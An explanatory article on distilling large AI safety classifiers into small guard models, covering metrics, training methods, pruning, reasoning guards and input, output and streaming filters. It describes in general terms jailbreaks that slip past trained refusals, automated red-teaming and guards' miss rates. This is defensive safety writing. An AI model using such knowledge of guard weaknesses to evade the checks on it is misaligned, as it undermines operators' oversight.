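# Distilled Small Models as Safety Guards for AI Systems

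## What a distilled safety guard is

A safety guard is a model that runs beside an AI assistant and checks whether a text, or an action the assistant is about to take, breaks a safety policy. It outputs a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe" with a score, which the surrounding software uses to let a message through, block it or send it for a closer look. The guard does not talk to the user. A distilled safety guard is a small guard trained to copy the verdicts of a larger model. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student, and only the student has to run after training.

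Engineers measure the size of these models in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical teacher has about 8 billion, and students range from about 4 million to about 1 billion.

### Why a separate guard, and why a cheap one

Companies already train their assistants to refuse dangerous requests. The main reason to add a second model is that trained refusal sometimes fails, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two open guard models, OpenAI describes a "defense in depth" approach in which it trains its models to respond safely and adds layers that check inputs and outputs. An attacker then has to get the same message past two models. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the July 2024 model card of an early small guard, makes the same case for using a guard, while acknowledging that a determined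 attacker can fool the guard when it is used alone. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two models fail on the same inputs.

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2024) point out in *SLM as Guardian* that building all the safety into the assistant makes training more expensive and can unintentionally make the assistant less helpful. With a separate guard, a company that meets a new kind of attack can also retrain the small model without changing the assistant.

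A guard has to check every message because nobody knows in advance which ones are harmful, so the computing it needs grows with total traffic, most of which is harmless. An earlier guard system from Anthropic added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these figures limited the system's practical use. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

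Memory is the tightest limit on phones. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, noted that phones of the time had 6 to 12 gigabytes of working memory, of which apps could use only a small portion. A guard with 7 billion parameters fills about 7 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Delay matters on any device because the user may be waiting while the guard runs. Without a graphics processor, guards of 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per request. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built a student of 66 million parameters that takes about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

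Distillation makes running the teacher mostly a one-time expense. The teacher that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used took about eight hours to label some 97,000 prompts and was not used again. In *HarmAug*, the student cost about a quarter as much to run as its teacher and needed about an eighth of the memory.

### Counting a guard's mistakes

Most guards give each case a score between 0 and 1 and flag any case that scores above a threshold the operator picks. A guard can make two kinds of error. It can flag something harmless, which is a false positive, or pass something harmful, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

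The counts below come from da Cruz Filho and colleagues. They ran a 0.5-billion-parameter student and its teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Guard | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (0.5 billion) | 4,078 | 1,683 | 23 | 577 |
| Teacher (8 billion) | 4,241 | 1,520 | 29 | 571 |

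In the student's row, the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flagged, 23 of 600, or 3.8%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it missed, 1,683 of 5,761, or 29.2%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it caught, 4,078 of 5,761, or 70.8%, so recall and the false negative rate always add to 100%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 4,078 of 4,101, or 99.4%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, and is 0.83 here. The teacher has a recall of 73.6% and an F1 of 0.85. It catches slightly more harmful prompts than the student, but both miss over a quarter of them. The difference in false positives, six prompts in 600, is too small to mean much.

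The correct answers in this test came from existing benchmark labels. If the teacher had supplied them, the scores would have measured fidelity, which is how often the student gives the same verdict as its teacher, whether or not that verdict is correct. Fidelity cannot be calculated from the table, because two guards with similar totals may misjudge different prompts.

The student's precision of 99.4% is high because nine in ten prompts in this test were harmful, which left few for it to flag wrongly. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful and the guard's two error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 708 harmful messages and about 38,300 harmless ones out of a million, a precision of about 2%. Precision in real use would probably be higher than that, since da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose many of the 600 harmless prompts because they look suspicious. Still, the calculation shows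 why operators of busy systems set strict thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their guards to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

F1 scores in different papers can also come from quite different tests. The same student that scores 0.83 at telling harmful from harmless scores between 0.50 and 0.57 on the main measure in the same paper. That measure is macro-F1, which averages over seven categories of harm and gives credit only when the guard names the right one.

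Unlike these figures, which all depend on the threshold, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) covers the full range of thresholds. To compute it, a tester starts with a threshold so strict that the guard flags almost nothing, loosens it step by step until the guard flags everything, and plots precision against recall at each step. AUPRC is 1 if every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one. For a guard that scores at random, it roughly equals the share of harmful cases in the test. AUPRC therefore measures how well a guard ranks cases, and it can be high even if the operator has set a bad threshold. Lee and colleagues could not compute it for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, because its software returns only verdicts, not the scores AUPRC requires.

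### What counts as distilled

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a small network on the probabilities that a larger network, or a group of them, gave to each possible answer. These probabilities are called soft labels, whereas a hard label keeps only the top answer. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, uses the word more broadly for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one.

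For guards, the most useful definition falls between these two. A guard is distilled if it was trained to match a larger model's judgements of the training examples. Those judgements can be hard labels, because with only two classes a soft label adds just a degree of confidence, which has not mattered much in practice. Lee and colleagues got their best student from hard labels, and Cunningham and colleagues saw similar results from soft labels and from the hard labels of their own data pipeline.

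This rules out fine-tuning on human labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name that learned from 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house experts. Any errors in those labels are the experts' own. Prompting a small general model isn't distillation either, because the developer writes out the policy and asks for a verdict without changing any parameters, so there is no student.

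Pruning and quantization are easier to confuse with distillation because engineers often use them alongside it. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey, lists all three as the most common ways to compress a model. Unlike distillation, neither pruning, which removes parts of a network, nor quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits, requires a teacher model.

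In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) used pruning, quantization and distillation on one guard. They pruned a general language model, Llama 3.2 1B, from 16 layers to 12 and narrowed the layers, which left 1.1 billion parameters. They then quantized most of those from 16 bits to 4, and cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a guard needs. These changes shrank the file from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes. Distillation from a Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters improved the verdicts, raising F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, but didn't make the model smaller.

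Distillation is harder to identify when a large model both writes and labels the messages used to train a small classifier. It is distillation if the large model read each message and judged it, because the classifier then learns to reproduce those judgements. This holds even when the developer has no access to the teacher's weights, a form that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls "black-box" distillation. But sometimes the label only records what the developer asked the large model to write. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) describes such training data for a guard of 3 billion parameters. A language model rewrote safe texts so that each version would break one policy and respect a very similar one. These labels contain no judgement for the guard to learn, so this is training on synthetic data rather than distillation. Usage varies, and Cunningham and colleagues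 apply the word "distilling" only to soft labels, in contrast to using the hard labels from their synthetic data.

The second case is the probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues trained one on soft labels from a much larger guard. This probe counts as a distilled guard, although its structure is nothing like its teacher's. Hinton and colleagues had already argued for treating a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular set of parameters. A probe is not independent, however, since it works only when attached to the assistant whose activations it reads. A probe trained on human labels would not be distilled, even if it were just as small and took as little compute to run.

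A pruned model also counts as a distilled guard if its makers retrain it on its parent's safety verdicts. If the parent is a general language model and the pruned copy learns to predict the same next words, the result is a distilled language model, even if someone later turns it into a guard by other means. Pruning followed by ordinary training on labelled examples does not qualify. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card of a later Meta guard, appears to describe this last process. Meta pruned the guard from a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and trained it further on data from earlier Llama Guards plus new examples, and the card mentions no teacher.

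The distinction matters because a small distilled guard can fail for largely unrelated reasons. It may be too small to learn a difficult distinction, it may have copied a mistake from its teacher, or its training examples may have left something out. The evidence on size is mixed. *UniGuard* (2026) emphasizes the training signal over size, and its guard of 0.6 billion parameters performed nearly as well as versions with 4 and 8 billion. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a guard of 395 million parameters that only outputs a label matched one of 1.24 billion that reasons before answering. But in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on reasoning models, larger guards within a family were consistently better at detection. These findings are compatible, because good training data may close the gap on some tests but not on harder ones.

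### Where guards work

Many guards check the messages that enter and leave a system. An input filter checks the user's message before the assistant reads it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when a harmful reply looks innocent out of context.

Other guards work inside the system, such as probes, which read activations. Text guards can also check the reasoning that some assistants write out before they answer; *TRACE* tests guards on prompts, reasoning and final replies separately. When an assistant acts as an agent, a guard can check its tool calls, the commands it uses to search the web, run code or send a message. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (2026), by the developer k33g, lists checking tool calls among the uses of IBM's Granite Guardian, along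 with checking prompts and replies. Operators can combine guards of either kind in a cascade, where a guard that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses using probes as the first guard in a cascade.

### From 2015 to late 2026

Hinton and colleagues published their distillation method in 2015, after Rich Caruana and collaborators had compressed a group of models into a single small one. On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton's large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft labels. Guards for chat assistants came much later. Llama Guard appeared in December 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and Inan and colleagues listed small size among the weaknesses of older moderation tools. Within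 a year developers were making guards smaller. In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a fine-tuned model with 86 million parameters plus 192 million for its vocabulary. *HarmAug* followed in October with a distilled guard of 435 million parameters. Classifiers of 110 to 125 million parameters already existed, but they were built for hate speech and did badly when Lee and colleagues tried them on conversations with assistants. Qwen (2025), the team behind Alibaba's open models, released the Qwen3Guard family in September 2025, including versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. By late 2026 many new guards were small and could read a policy that the operator writes in plain language. Shieldstral does this with 3 billion parameters and PolicyLM with 1.7 billion. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents PolicyLM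 as fast enough for live chat and calls it a "decision model", meaning that it returns scores for preset answers instead of writing text. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced another decision model two weeks later.

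## How a large safety model is distilled into a small one

To distil a guard, a developer collects prompts and replies, has the large model (the teacher) label each one, and trains the small model (the student) to reproduce those labels. The developer then sets the student's threshold for flagging text. The training is mostly standard machine learning, but the choice of texts, labels and threshold strongly affects what the guard will miss.

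### Collecting and labelling the texts

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues took their prompts from 24 public datasets and deleted any training prompt that also appeared in their test set, because a student model can get a prompt right by memorising it. They then compared several guards as possible teachers. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 and the lowest false positive rate. Because a student can't learn a category that its teacher never uses, it also mattered that this model assigned the labels for self-harm and sensitive information, which a version with 1 billion parameters rarely produced.

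Some of the teacher's errors were easy to spot because it marked about 240 requests as safe in two collections that contain only harmful ones. The team rechecked these requests with the smaller guard, then against the collections' own labels, and deleted the 90 that neither check resolved. They also added the sensitive-information label to 1,711 prompts containing made-up personal data, since the teacher assigned that category too rarely. Errors can be corrected this way only when the right answer is available from a source other than the teacher. The student inherits the rest, which is why da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling". The student can also inherit the teacher's labeling habits. For example, the teacher almost never put a prompt in two categories, and the student with 0.5 billion parameters never did.

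About 68% of the training prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 of the 97,000 concerned self-harm. A student can reach a low average error on such data by calling nearly everything safe. To prevent this, the team weighted harmful examples in each category by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a limit of 12. The weight for self-harm was about 9. Without these weights, the recall of a student with about 4 million parameters fell from 49% to 26%. Its false positive rate also fell, from 17% to 9%, because it flagged fewer prompts overall. The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, so lowering it might have recovered some of the lost recall.

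The team left the threshold alone because the examples they had set aside for tuning were all harmful, so tuning on them would have lowered the threshold without accounting for false positives. A developer needs a good sample of harmless messages to set a threshold, and needs to set it on the finished model. When the team stored the 0.5-billion-parameter student with 8 bits per number, its macro-F1 dropped from 0.50 to 0.47 at the same threshold, probably because rounding moved some borderline scores across it.

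### The loss function

During training, a loss function measures how far the student's output is from the desired one, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to make the loss smaller. Lee and colleagues use a common loss for distillation, which compares the student with both the teacher and the label that came with the dataset:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ · BCE(label, student)

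KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the teacher gives a text the probability p of being harmful and the student gives it q, then

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the student agrees exactly with the teacher. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which compares the student with the dataset's label c, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless:

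BCE = −[c · ln q + (1 − c) · ln(1 − q)]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts relative to the teacher. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose the teacher scores a prompt at 0.8, the student scores it at 0.6, and the dataset labels it harmful. With λ at 0.5:

- KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09
- BCE = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51
- loss = 0.5 · 0.09 + 0.5 · 0.51 ≈ 0.30

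If the teacher instead supplies a hard label, its probability of 0.8 becomes 1. The KL term is then ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, the same as the BCE term, and the loss is also about 0.51.

Where the training data has its own labels, the student is trained toward a weighted average of the teacher's score and the label, because the loss for a single text is smallest when q = (1 − λ)p + λc. In the example, this target is 0.9 with the teacher's soft label and 1 with the hard one. If the dataset had labelled the same prompt harmless, the soft label would give a target of 0.4, below the usual threshold of 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the target falls on the dataset's side of that threshold whenever the teacher is less than certain. If a hard teacher label contradicts the dataset's label, the target is exactly 0.5.

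### HarmAug

Developers train guards on labelled datasets that contain too few kinds of harmful request, so a small student tends to miss new kinds. HarmAug is a method for adding more kinds to the training data. Lee and colleagues started with the training portion of WildGuardMix, a public collection of requests and replies with safety labels, and used a 2-billion-parameter language model to write 100,000 more harmful requests. For each new request, one model wrote a refusal and another wrote a harmful reply. The dataset also included each new request without a reply, so that the student would learn to judge requests alone. The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, then labelled all 300,000 new examples.

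The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. An encoder processes a whole text at once and outputs a score, whereas a generative model like Llama Guard produces its classification as text, one token at a time.

Lee and colleagues tested on four public datasets. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain only requests, while HarmBench and the test portion of WildGuardMix pair requests with replies.

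| Test set | Teacher, F1 | Student without added data, F1 | Student with added data, F1 | Teacher, AUPRC | Student without added data, AUPRC | Student with added data, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
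| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The added data raised the student's average F1 from 0.727 to 0.736, which is little more than the variation between training runs. AUPRC rose from 0.796 to 0.836, a gain several times larger than that variation, so the extra requests mainly improved how well the student ranks cases. A much simpler method, which swaps, inserts and deletes words in the existing requests, reached an AUPRC of 0.816, about half the gain. When Lee and colleagues left out the copies without replies, AUPRC dropped to 0.763, lower than with no added data.

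The model that wrote the requests did not have to be large. Students trained on requests from models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters had an AUPRC of 0.81 to 0.82, slightly worse than the student trained on requests from the 2-billion-parameter model. Adding requests kept improving the student up to 100,000 requests, but by smaller and smaller amounts, possibly because the requests had become repetitive.

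Lee and colleagues measured the speed, memory use and cost of both models on a data-centre graphics processor. The student took 43 microseconds per token, compared with 173 for the teacher, and its peak memory was 3.4 gigabytes instead of 28.8. Checking the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents instead of 8.3. The student needed less than 1% of the teacher's arithmetic per token, but still took about a quarter of the time and money. One likely reason is that DeBERTa can't use a popular technique for speeding up this kind of network. The team did not test the student on a phone, where 3.4 gigabytes would be a lot of memory for an app.

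They also trained smaller versions of DeBERTa with the same data:

| Parameters (millions) | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Peak memory, relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.644 | 0.759 | 3% |
| 142 | 0.678 | 0.795 | 6% |
| 184 | 0.709 | 0.809 | 7% |
| 435 | 0.736 | 0.836 | 12% |

Within the DeBERTa family, larger students always performed better. Across families, the type of model sometimes mattered more than its size. Qwen2, a generative model with 494 million parameters, had an AUPRC of 0.706, lower than that of the smallest DeBERTa. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had less clear-cut results. Their generative student, also from the Qwen family, had a false positive rate of 3.8%, lower than the 10.3% and 20.7% of their two encoders.

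### Updating the student and using it in place of the teacher

A small guard also takes less compute to update when attackers find new jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues tested this with a type of jailbreak on which both teacher and student had an AUPRC below 0.5. They trained both models further on 25 examples of it, mixed with WildGuardMix data so that the models would not lose what they had already learned. After 200 training steps, the student's AUPRC was above 0.9 on the new jailbreak and still above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The teacher took twice as long to train and still did poorly on the new jailbreak. The result shows that the student could quickly learn one particular attack, but with only 25 examples it gives little evidence of whether the student would recognise variations.

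The second test replaced the teacher with the student for red-teaming, in which developers look for prompts that draw harmful replies from an assistant so they can fix the weakness. One way to automate the search is to train a language model to write such prompts and reward it when a guard scores the results as harmful. This training calls the guard many times. It took 17 hours and 23 minutes with the teacher giving the rewards, and 9 hours and 8 minutes with the student.

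To check the results, Lee and colleagues had the teacher score 1,024 of the prompts that each trained model produced. Prompts from the search with the student averaged 0.82, while those from the search with the teacher averaged 0.99. When two older hate-speech classifiers were used in place of the student, the prompts scored 0.84 with those classifiers but 0.00 with the teacher, so the search had found texts that only the classifiers rated as harmful. The experiment is a demanding test of the student's fidelity to the teacher, because the search favors prompts that the stand-in overrates. But it can't reveal harmful prompts to which the student gives low scores, because the search rewards high ones.

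### How a student can outscore its teacher

The HarmAug student had a higher average F1 and AUPRC than its teacher, but nearly all of that lead comes from ToxicChat. On the other three test sets together, the teacher is slightly ahead, with an average F1 of 0.782 to the student's 0.771 and an average AUPRC of 0.867 to 0.863. Lee and colleagues also write that the student has a higher AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation, but their main results show 0.879 for the student and 0.887 for the teacher.

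This teacher performs poorly on ToxicChat. The first Llama Guard, an older and slightly smaller model, reached an AUPRC of 0.700 there, compared with 0.482 for Llama Guard 3. The student already scored 0.684 without the added data, so its advantage over the teacher probably came from the WildGuardMix labels in its loss. The teacher did not produce those labels, and they may fit ToxicChat's definition of harm better than Meta's policy does.

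The student's higher score on WildGuardMix is easier to explain. The student was trained on one part of the dataset and tested on another, so it had already seen thousands of texts with the same style and labelling rules. The teacher was applying rules that Meta wrote for a different taxonomy of harms. The higher score shows that the student learned how WildGuardMix labels harm, but not that it classifies harm better in general. On HarmBench, where the student had no such advantage, the teacher did better.

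da Cruz Filho and colleagues offer a useful comparison because their students learned almost entirely from the teacher's labels and faced test labels that the teacher had no part in. On the test set they treat as their main reference, the student with 0.5 billion parameters and the one with 66 million both had a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the teacher had 0.56. The 66-million-parameter student did catch more harmful prompts over the whole benchmark, 77.1% compared with 73.6%. But it also wrongly flagged 10.3% of harmless prompts, more than twice the teacher's 4.8%. Lowering the teacher's threshold would have had a similar effect.

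### Soft and hard labels

Hinton and colleagues used soft labels because their networks chose among many classes, and the teacher's small probabilities for the wrong answers showed which classes resemble each other, for instance that a certain handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. A guard that chooses only between safe and unsafe has just one wrong answer, so its soft labels can't provide this kind of information.

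Lee and colleagues compared soft and hard labels by varying the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature moves the probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature of zero turns them into hard labels. The students did best at zero, possibly because most of the teacher's probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The paper prints the teacher's probabilities for 16 generated requests, and 13 of them are within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so soft and hard labels are almost the same for those requests.

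Cunningham and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels when they trained their probe, but the two sets of labels also came from different sources. A large classifier produced the soft labels, and the pipeline that had generated the training data produced the hard labels. The similar results could mean that soft labels add nothing, or that they add a little and the pipeline's labels were slightly more accurate.

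Soft labels could still be useful for guards that also name the category of harm, since these guards have a dozen or more possible answers, as in Hinton's experiments. Fedorov and colleagues trained on the teacher's full scores and report that this helped their guard learn how the teacher spreads probability over the categories, but they did not compare this with training on hard labels. Hard labels are a sensible default for a plain yes-or-no guard. They are also easier to get, because many teachers return only a verdict.

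### Pruning before distilling

Fedorov and colleagues made their student, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, by cutting down a larger model rather than starting with an existing small model such as DeBERTa. They ran text through the larger model and measured how much each layer changed the numbers passing through it. They removed the layers that changed them least, then removed the units with the weakest signals from the remaining layers. They then trained the smaller model, rounding its parameters to 4 bits at every step so that it could adapt to the loss of precision. This training included distillation, in which the student learned to match the teacher's scores for each output token.

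The finished guard runs on an ordinary Android phone, where it takes up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token. In English, its F1 of 0.904 is close to the 0.939 of Llama Guard 3 8B, but its false positive rate is 8.4%, compared with 4.0%. The difference in false positive rates is larger in some other languages. In German, the small guard wrongly flags 13.5% of harmless conversations and Llama Guard 3 8B flags 3.2%, even though their F1 scores differ by only 0.03.

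These results come from pruning, quantization and distillation together, so they don't show which of the three caused the extra false positives. Comparing the compressed guard with Llama Guard 3-1B, which was built from the same language model without this compression, helps a little. The compressed guard is slightly better in English, but its false positive rate is 7.2% instead of 1.2% in French and 13.5% instead of 6.0% in German. This suggests that compression does some harm outside English, more than a 1.3-point gain from distillation would make up for.

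### Learning from written reasoning

The student has more to learn from when the large teacher model explains its verdicts. The teacher writes out, step by step, why a text does or doesn't break the policy, and the student learns to reproduce both the explanation and the verdict. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a common way to build guards that reason, and follows an earlier guard, GuardReasoner. But the student then has to write an explanation for every message it checks, which can take far longer than giving only a verdict.

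*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents CoLaGuard, a guard intended to gain the benefit of reasoning without the delay of writing it out. Each training example contains a prompt, a reply, a verdict on both and a step-by-step explanation. The guard first learns to write out the steps, and later in training it learns to replace them with internal computation so that it can give its verdict directly. The design is based on the idea that explanations provide a richer training signal than labels alone.

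*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* casts doubt on that idea. The researchers trained guards on the same examples with and without the explanations and kept everything else fixed. The explanations did not improve accuracy. The guard trained without them kept far more of its recall at a strict false positive rate and was robust to errors in the training labels. The researchers note that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference, so explanations could still help on harder cases. Until someone demonstrates that, there is little reason to spend compute on them in a guard that checks every message.

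### Training the teacher on misleading examples

Changing the teacher is another way to improve the student. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a guard developed at Apple for short queries such as music searches. A guard that has no information about the song "I Deserve to Bleed" can mistake a search for songs like it for a sign of self-harm. ADRAG therefore looks up similar queries in a store of labelled examples and reads them together with the new one.

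The lookup can also mislead the guard, because a harmless query may bring up a hateful one that uses nearly the same words. To prepare the teacher for this, Guo and colleagues trained it on deliberately flawed lookups as well as good ones. Some flawed examples contradicted the correct label, some were only loosely related to the query, and some contained typing errors. Across six datasets, a model of 395 million parameters had an average F1 of 0.557 with ordinary training. Adding the lookup raised this only to 0.563, and training on flawed lookups raised it to 0.600. A distilled student of 149 million parameters reached 0.592, keeping most of the improvement at well under half the size.

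The distillation had three phases. First, the teacher trained alone. Then both models trained together, with the student training to match the teacher's scores as they changed. Finally, the student continued training with the teacher frozen. The best loss weights in a search were 0.6 for matching the teacher and 0.4 for matching the labels, close to the equal weights in HarmAug.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model of the student's size directly, without a teacher. Comparing it with the student isolates what distillation contributes, because the two models are the same size. Over ten test sets, the directly trained model had an average F1 of 0.792 after 600 attempts to find good training settings. The distilled model had 0.821 after only 100 attempts, and the teacher had 0.831.

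ADRAG's teacher was smaller than HarmAug's student, so the experiment does not show how well distillation works across a much larger gap in size. Guo and colleagues also report that ADRAG comes close to guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data from outside its training set. However, its store contained examples from the training portions of the datasets used for testing, so ADRAG could look up labelled examples very similar to the test cases, while the larger guards could not.

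The experiments also support using an encoder as the student. An encoder with 395 million parameters did better than a generative model with 2.8 billion.

### Distilling the guard into the assistant

A phone may not have room for even a small second model. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) therefore distill the assistant and its guard into the assistant itself. The teacher is the assistant with a guard that checks its replies and replaces unsafe ones with a standard refusal. The student is the same assistant with a soft prompt, which consists of 100 learned vectors that precede the user's message. A soft prompt works like a written instruction, except that its vectors don't correspond to words. The assistant's parameters don't change.

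Training requires only prompts, because the guard provides the labels. The assistant writes a reply to each prompt, and the guard estimates how likely that reply is to be safe. If the estimate is 0.9, training pushes the student mainly towards giving the same reply and slightly towards refusing. If it is 0.1, training pushes the student mainly towards refusing and only slightly towards giving that reply.

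One version of the method minimises the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the student and the original system give to the same set of replies. If this distance is 0.05 for a prompt, the student's chance of giving an unsafe reply to that prompt is at most 5 percentage points higher than the original system's. Alfarra and colleagues prove a general bound of this type. The bound is useful only where the distance is small, and training reduces the distance on the training prompts but does not guarantee that it will be small on unusual ones.

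Alfarra and colleagues found that an assistant with 1 billion parameters gave safe replies on HarmBench 71% of the time alone and 99% of the time with a guard, but adding the guard roughly doubled both memory and computation. For two larger assistants, the soft prompt improved safety by about 20% while adding less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation. The gain on a collection of jailbreaks was smaller, at over 5%. The soft prompt also made the assistants somewhat less capable. One with 3 billion parameters fell from 52.5% to 48.5% on a school mathematics test, and to 45.1% with a different version of the loss.

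The safety scores may be slightly too high. Llama Guard 3 1B supplied the training signal and Llama Guard 3 8B scored the results, so a harmful reply that both models classify as safe would count as a success. The method also removes the second layer of defence, since no separate model checks the reply. The operator has no score to set a threshold on and can't update the guard without retraining the soft prompt. For a device that can run only one model, the method is still an improvement over having no guard.

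## Filters on a system's inputs and outputs

How well a guard can judge a message or reply depends partly on how much of the conversation it receives. Better training can't make up for text that the surrounding software doesn't pass to the guard.

### What each filter can see

An input filter checks the user's request before the assistant answers. If a user asks for a short story in which a poisoner explains her method to a detective, an input filter could easily flag the request because some possible replies would contain usable instructions. But the assistant's reply might mention only a bitter taste in the tea, and a guard that checked the reply would have no reason to block it.

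Input filters judge a prompt before the reply exists, so developers disagree about how strict they should be. Qwen's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that guards and test sets label prompts less consistently than replies. It suggests that some test sets follow a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the assistant will answer safely, while others "prevent at source" by blocking them. An operator who also checks replies can use a more lenient input filter.

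An output filter receives only the reply, not the request that prompted it. The reply "Crush it into something with a strong taste and she won't notice" looks like advice on drugging someone, but it is harmless if the user asked how to give a cat its worming tablet.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter guard on replies without the requests that led to them. The replies came from Russian role-play conversations in which users had attempted jailbreaks. The guard wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, including 22 of the 40 refusals. The missing requests may not be the only cause, since the role-play style was unusual and the test presented each reply as if a user had written it. On two other collections tested in the same way, the guard wrongly flagged only 4% and 19% of harmless replies.

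An exchange classifier sees the request and the reply together, so it could get both the story and the cat examples right. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a gain in resistance to jailbreaks when Anthropic adopted one. But a guard may also need to know what the product is for. If a user asks for code that breaks into a login page and the assistant writes it, this is harmless when the product is a course for security staff and the page is a practice target. The conversation may never mention the course, so the operator would have to tell the guard about it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Shieldstral* that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could be very harmful on a mental health platform, and that most guards still label it the same way in both.

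The same model can often work in more than one position, but its rules may need to change. For example, Qwen3Guard uses its "jailbreak" category only for user messages, and classifies replies by the harm they could do themselves.

### Checking a reply while the assistant writes it

Chat assistants usually display a reply as they write it. If the guard can only check a complete reply, the operator must either make the user wait or show unchecked text. An ordinary guard can check the unfinished reply at intervals, but it may have to reread everything from the start each time. For a reply of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models write one at a time), checking every 32 tokens means reading 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the reply.

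Qwen's streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, avoids this by keeping the results of its earlier computation and reading each new token once. It has two small classifiers attached to the last layer of a language model. One judges the user's message, which the software sends to the guard and the assistant at the same time. The other classifies the reply as safe, controversial or unsafe after every token. The guard flags the reply only when two verdicts in a row are controversial or unsafe, so a single odd token does not stop the reply.

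To train this guard, Qwen needed to know where each unsafe reply became unsafe, but its existing labels covered only whole replies. To find that point automatically, Qwen had several language models continue each reply from every token, and the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard classified the results. If at least 85% of the continuations from a token were unsafe or controversial, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, checked whether the text up to that token was already unsafe. Qwen added this second check because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening with harmful text. Qwen marked the first token that met both conditions as the start of the unsafe part.

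The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that streaming lowers F1 by about two percentage points on average. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. Some losses were much larger. On prompts in 40 languages, the 0.6-billion-parameter version fell from 74.8% to 64.4%, even though the streaming guard reads the whole prompt before judging it. Partial text can't explain that drop, so the change in design or training must have contributed.

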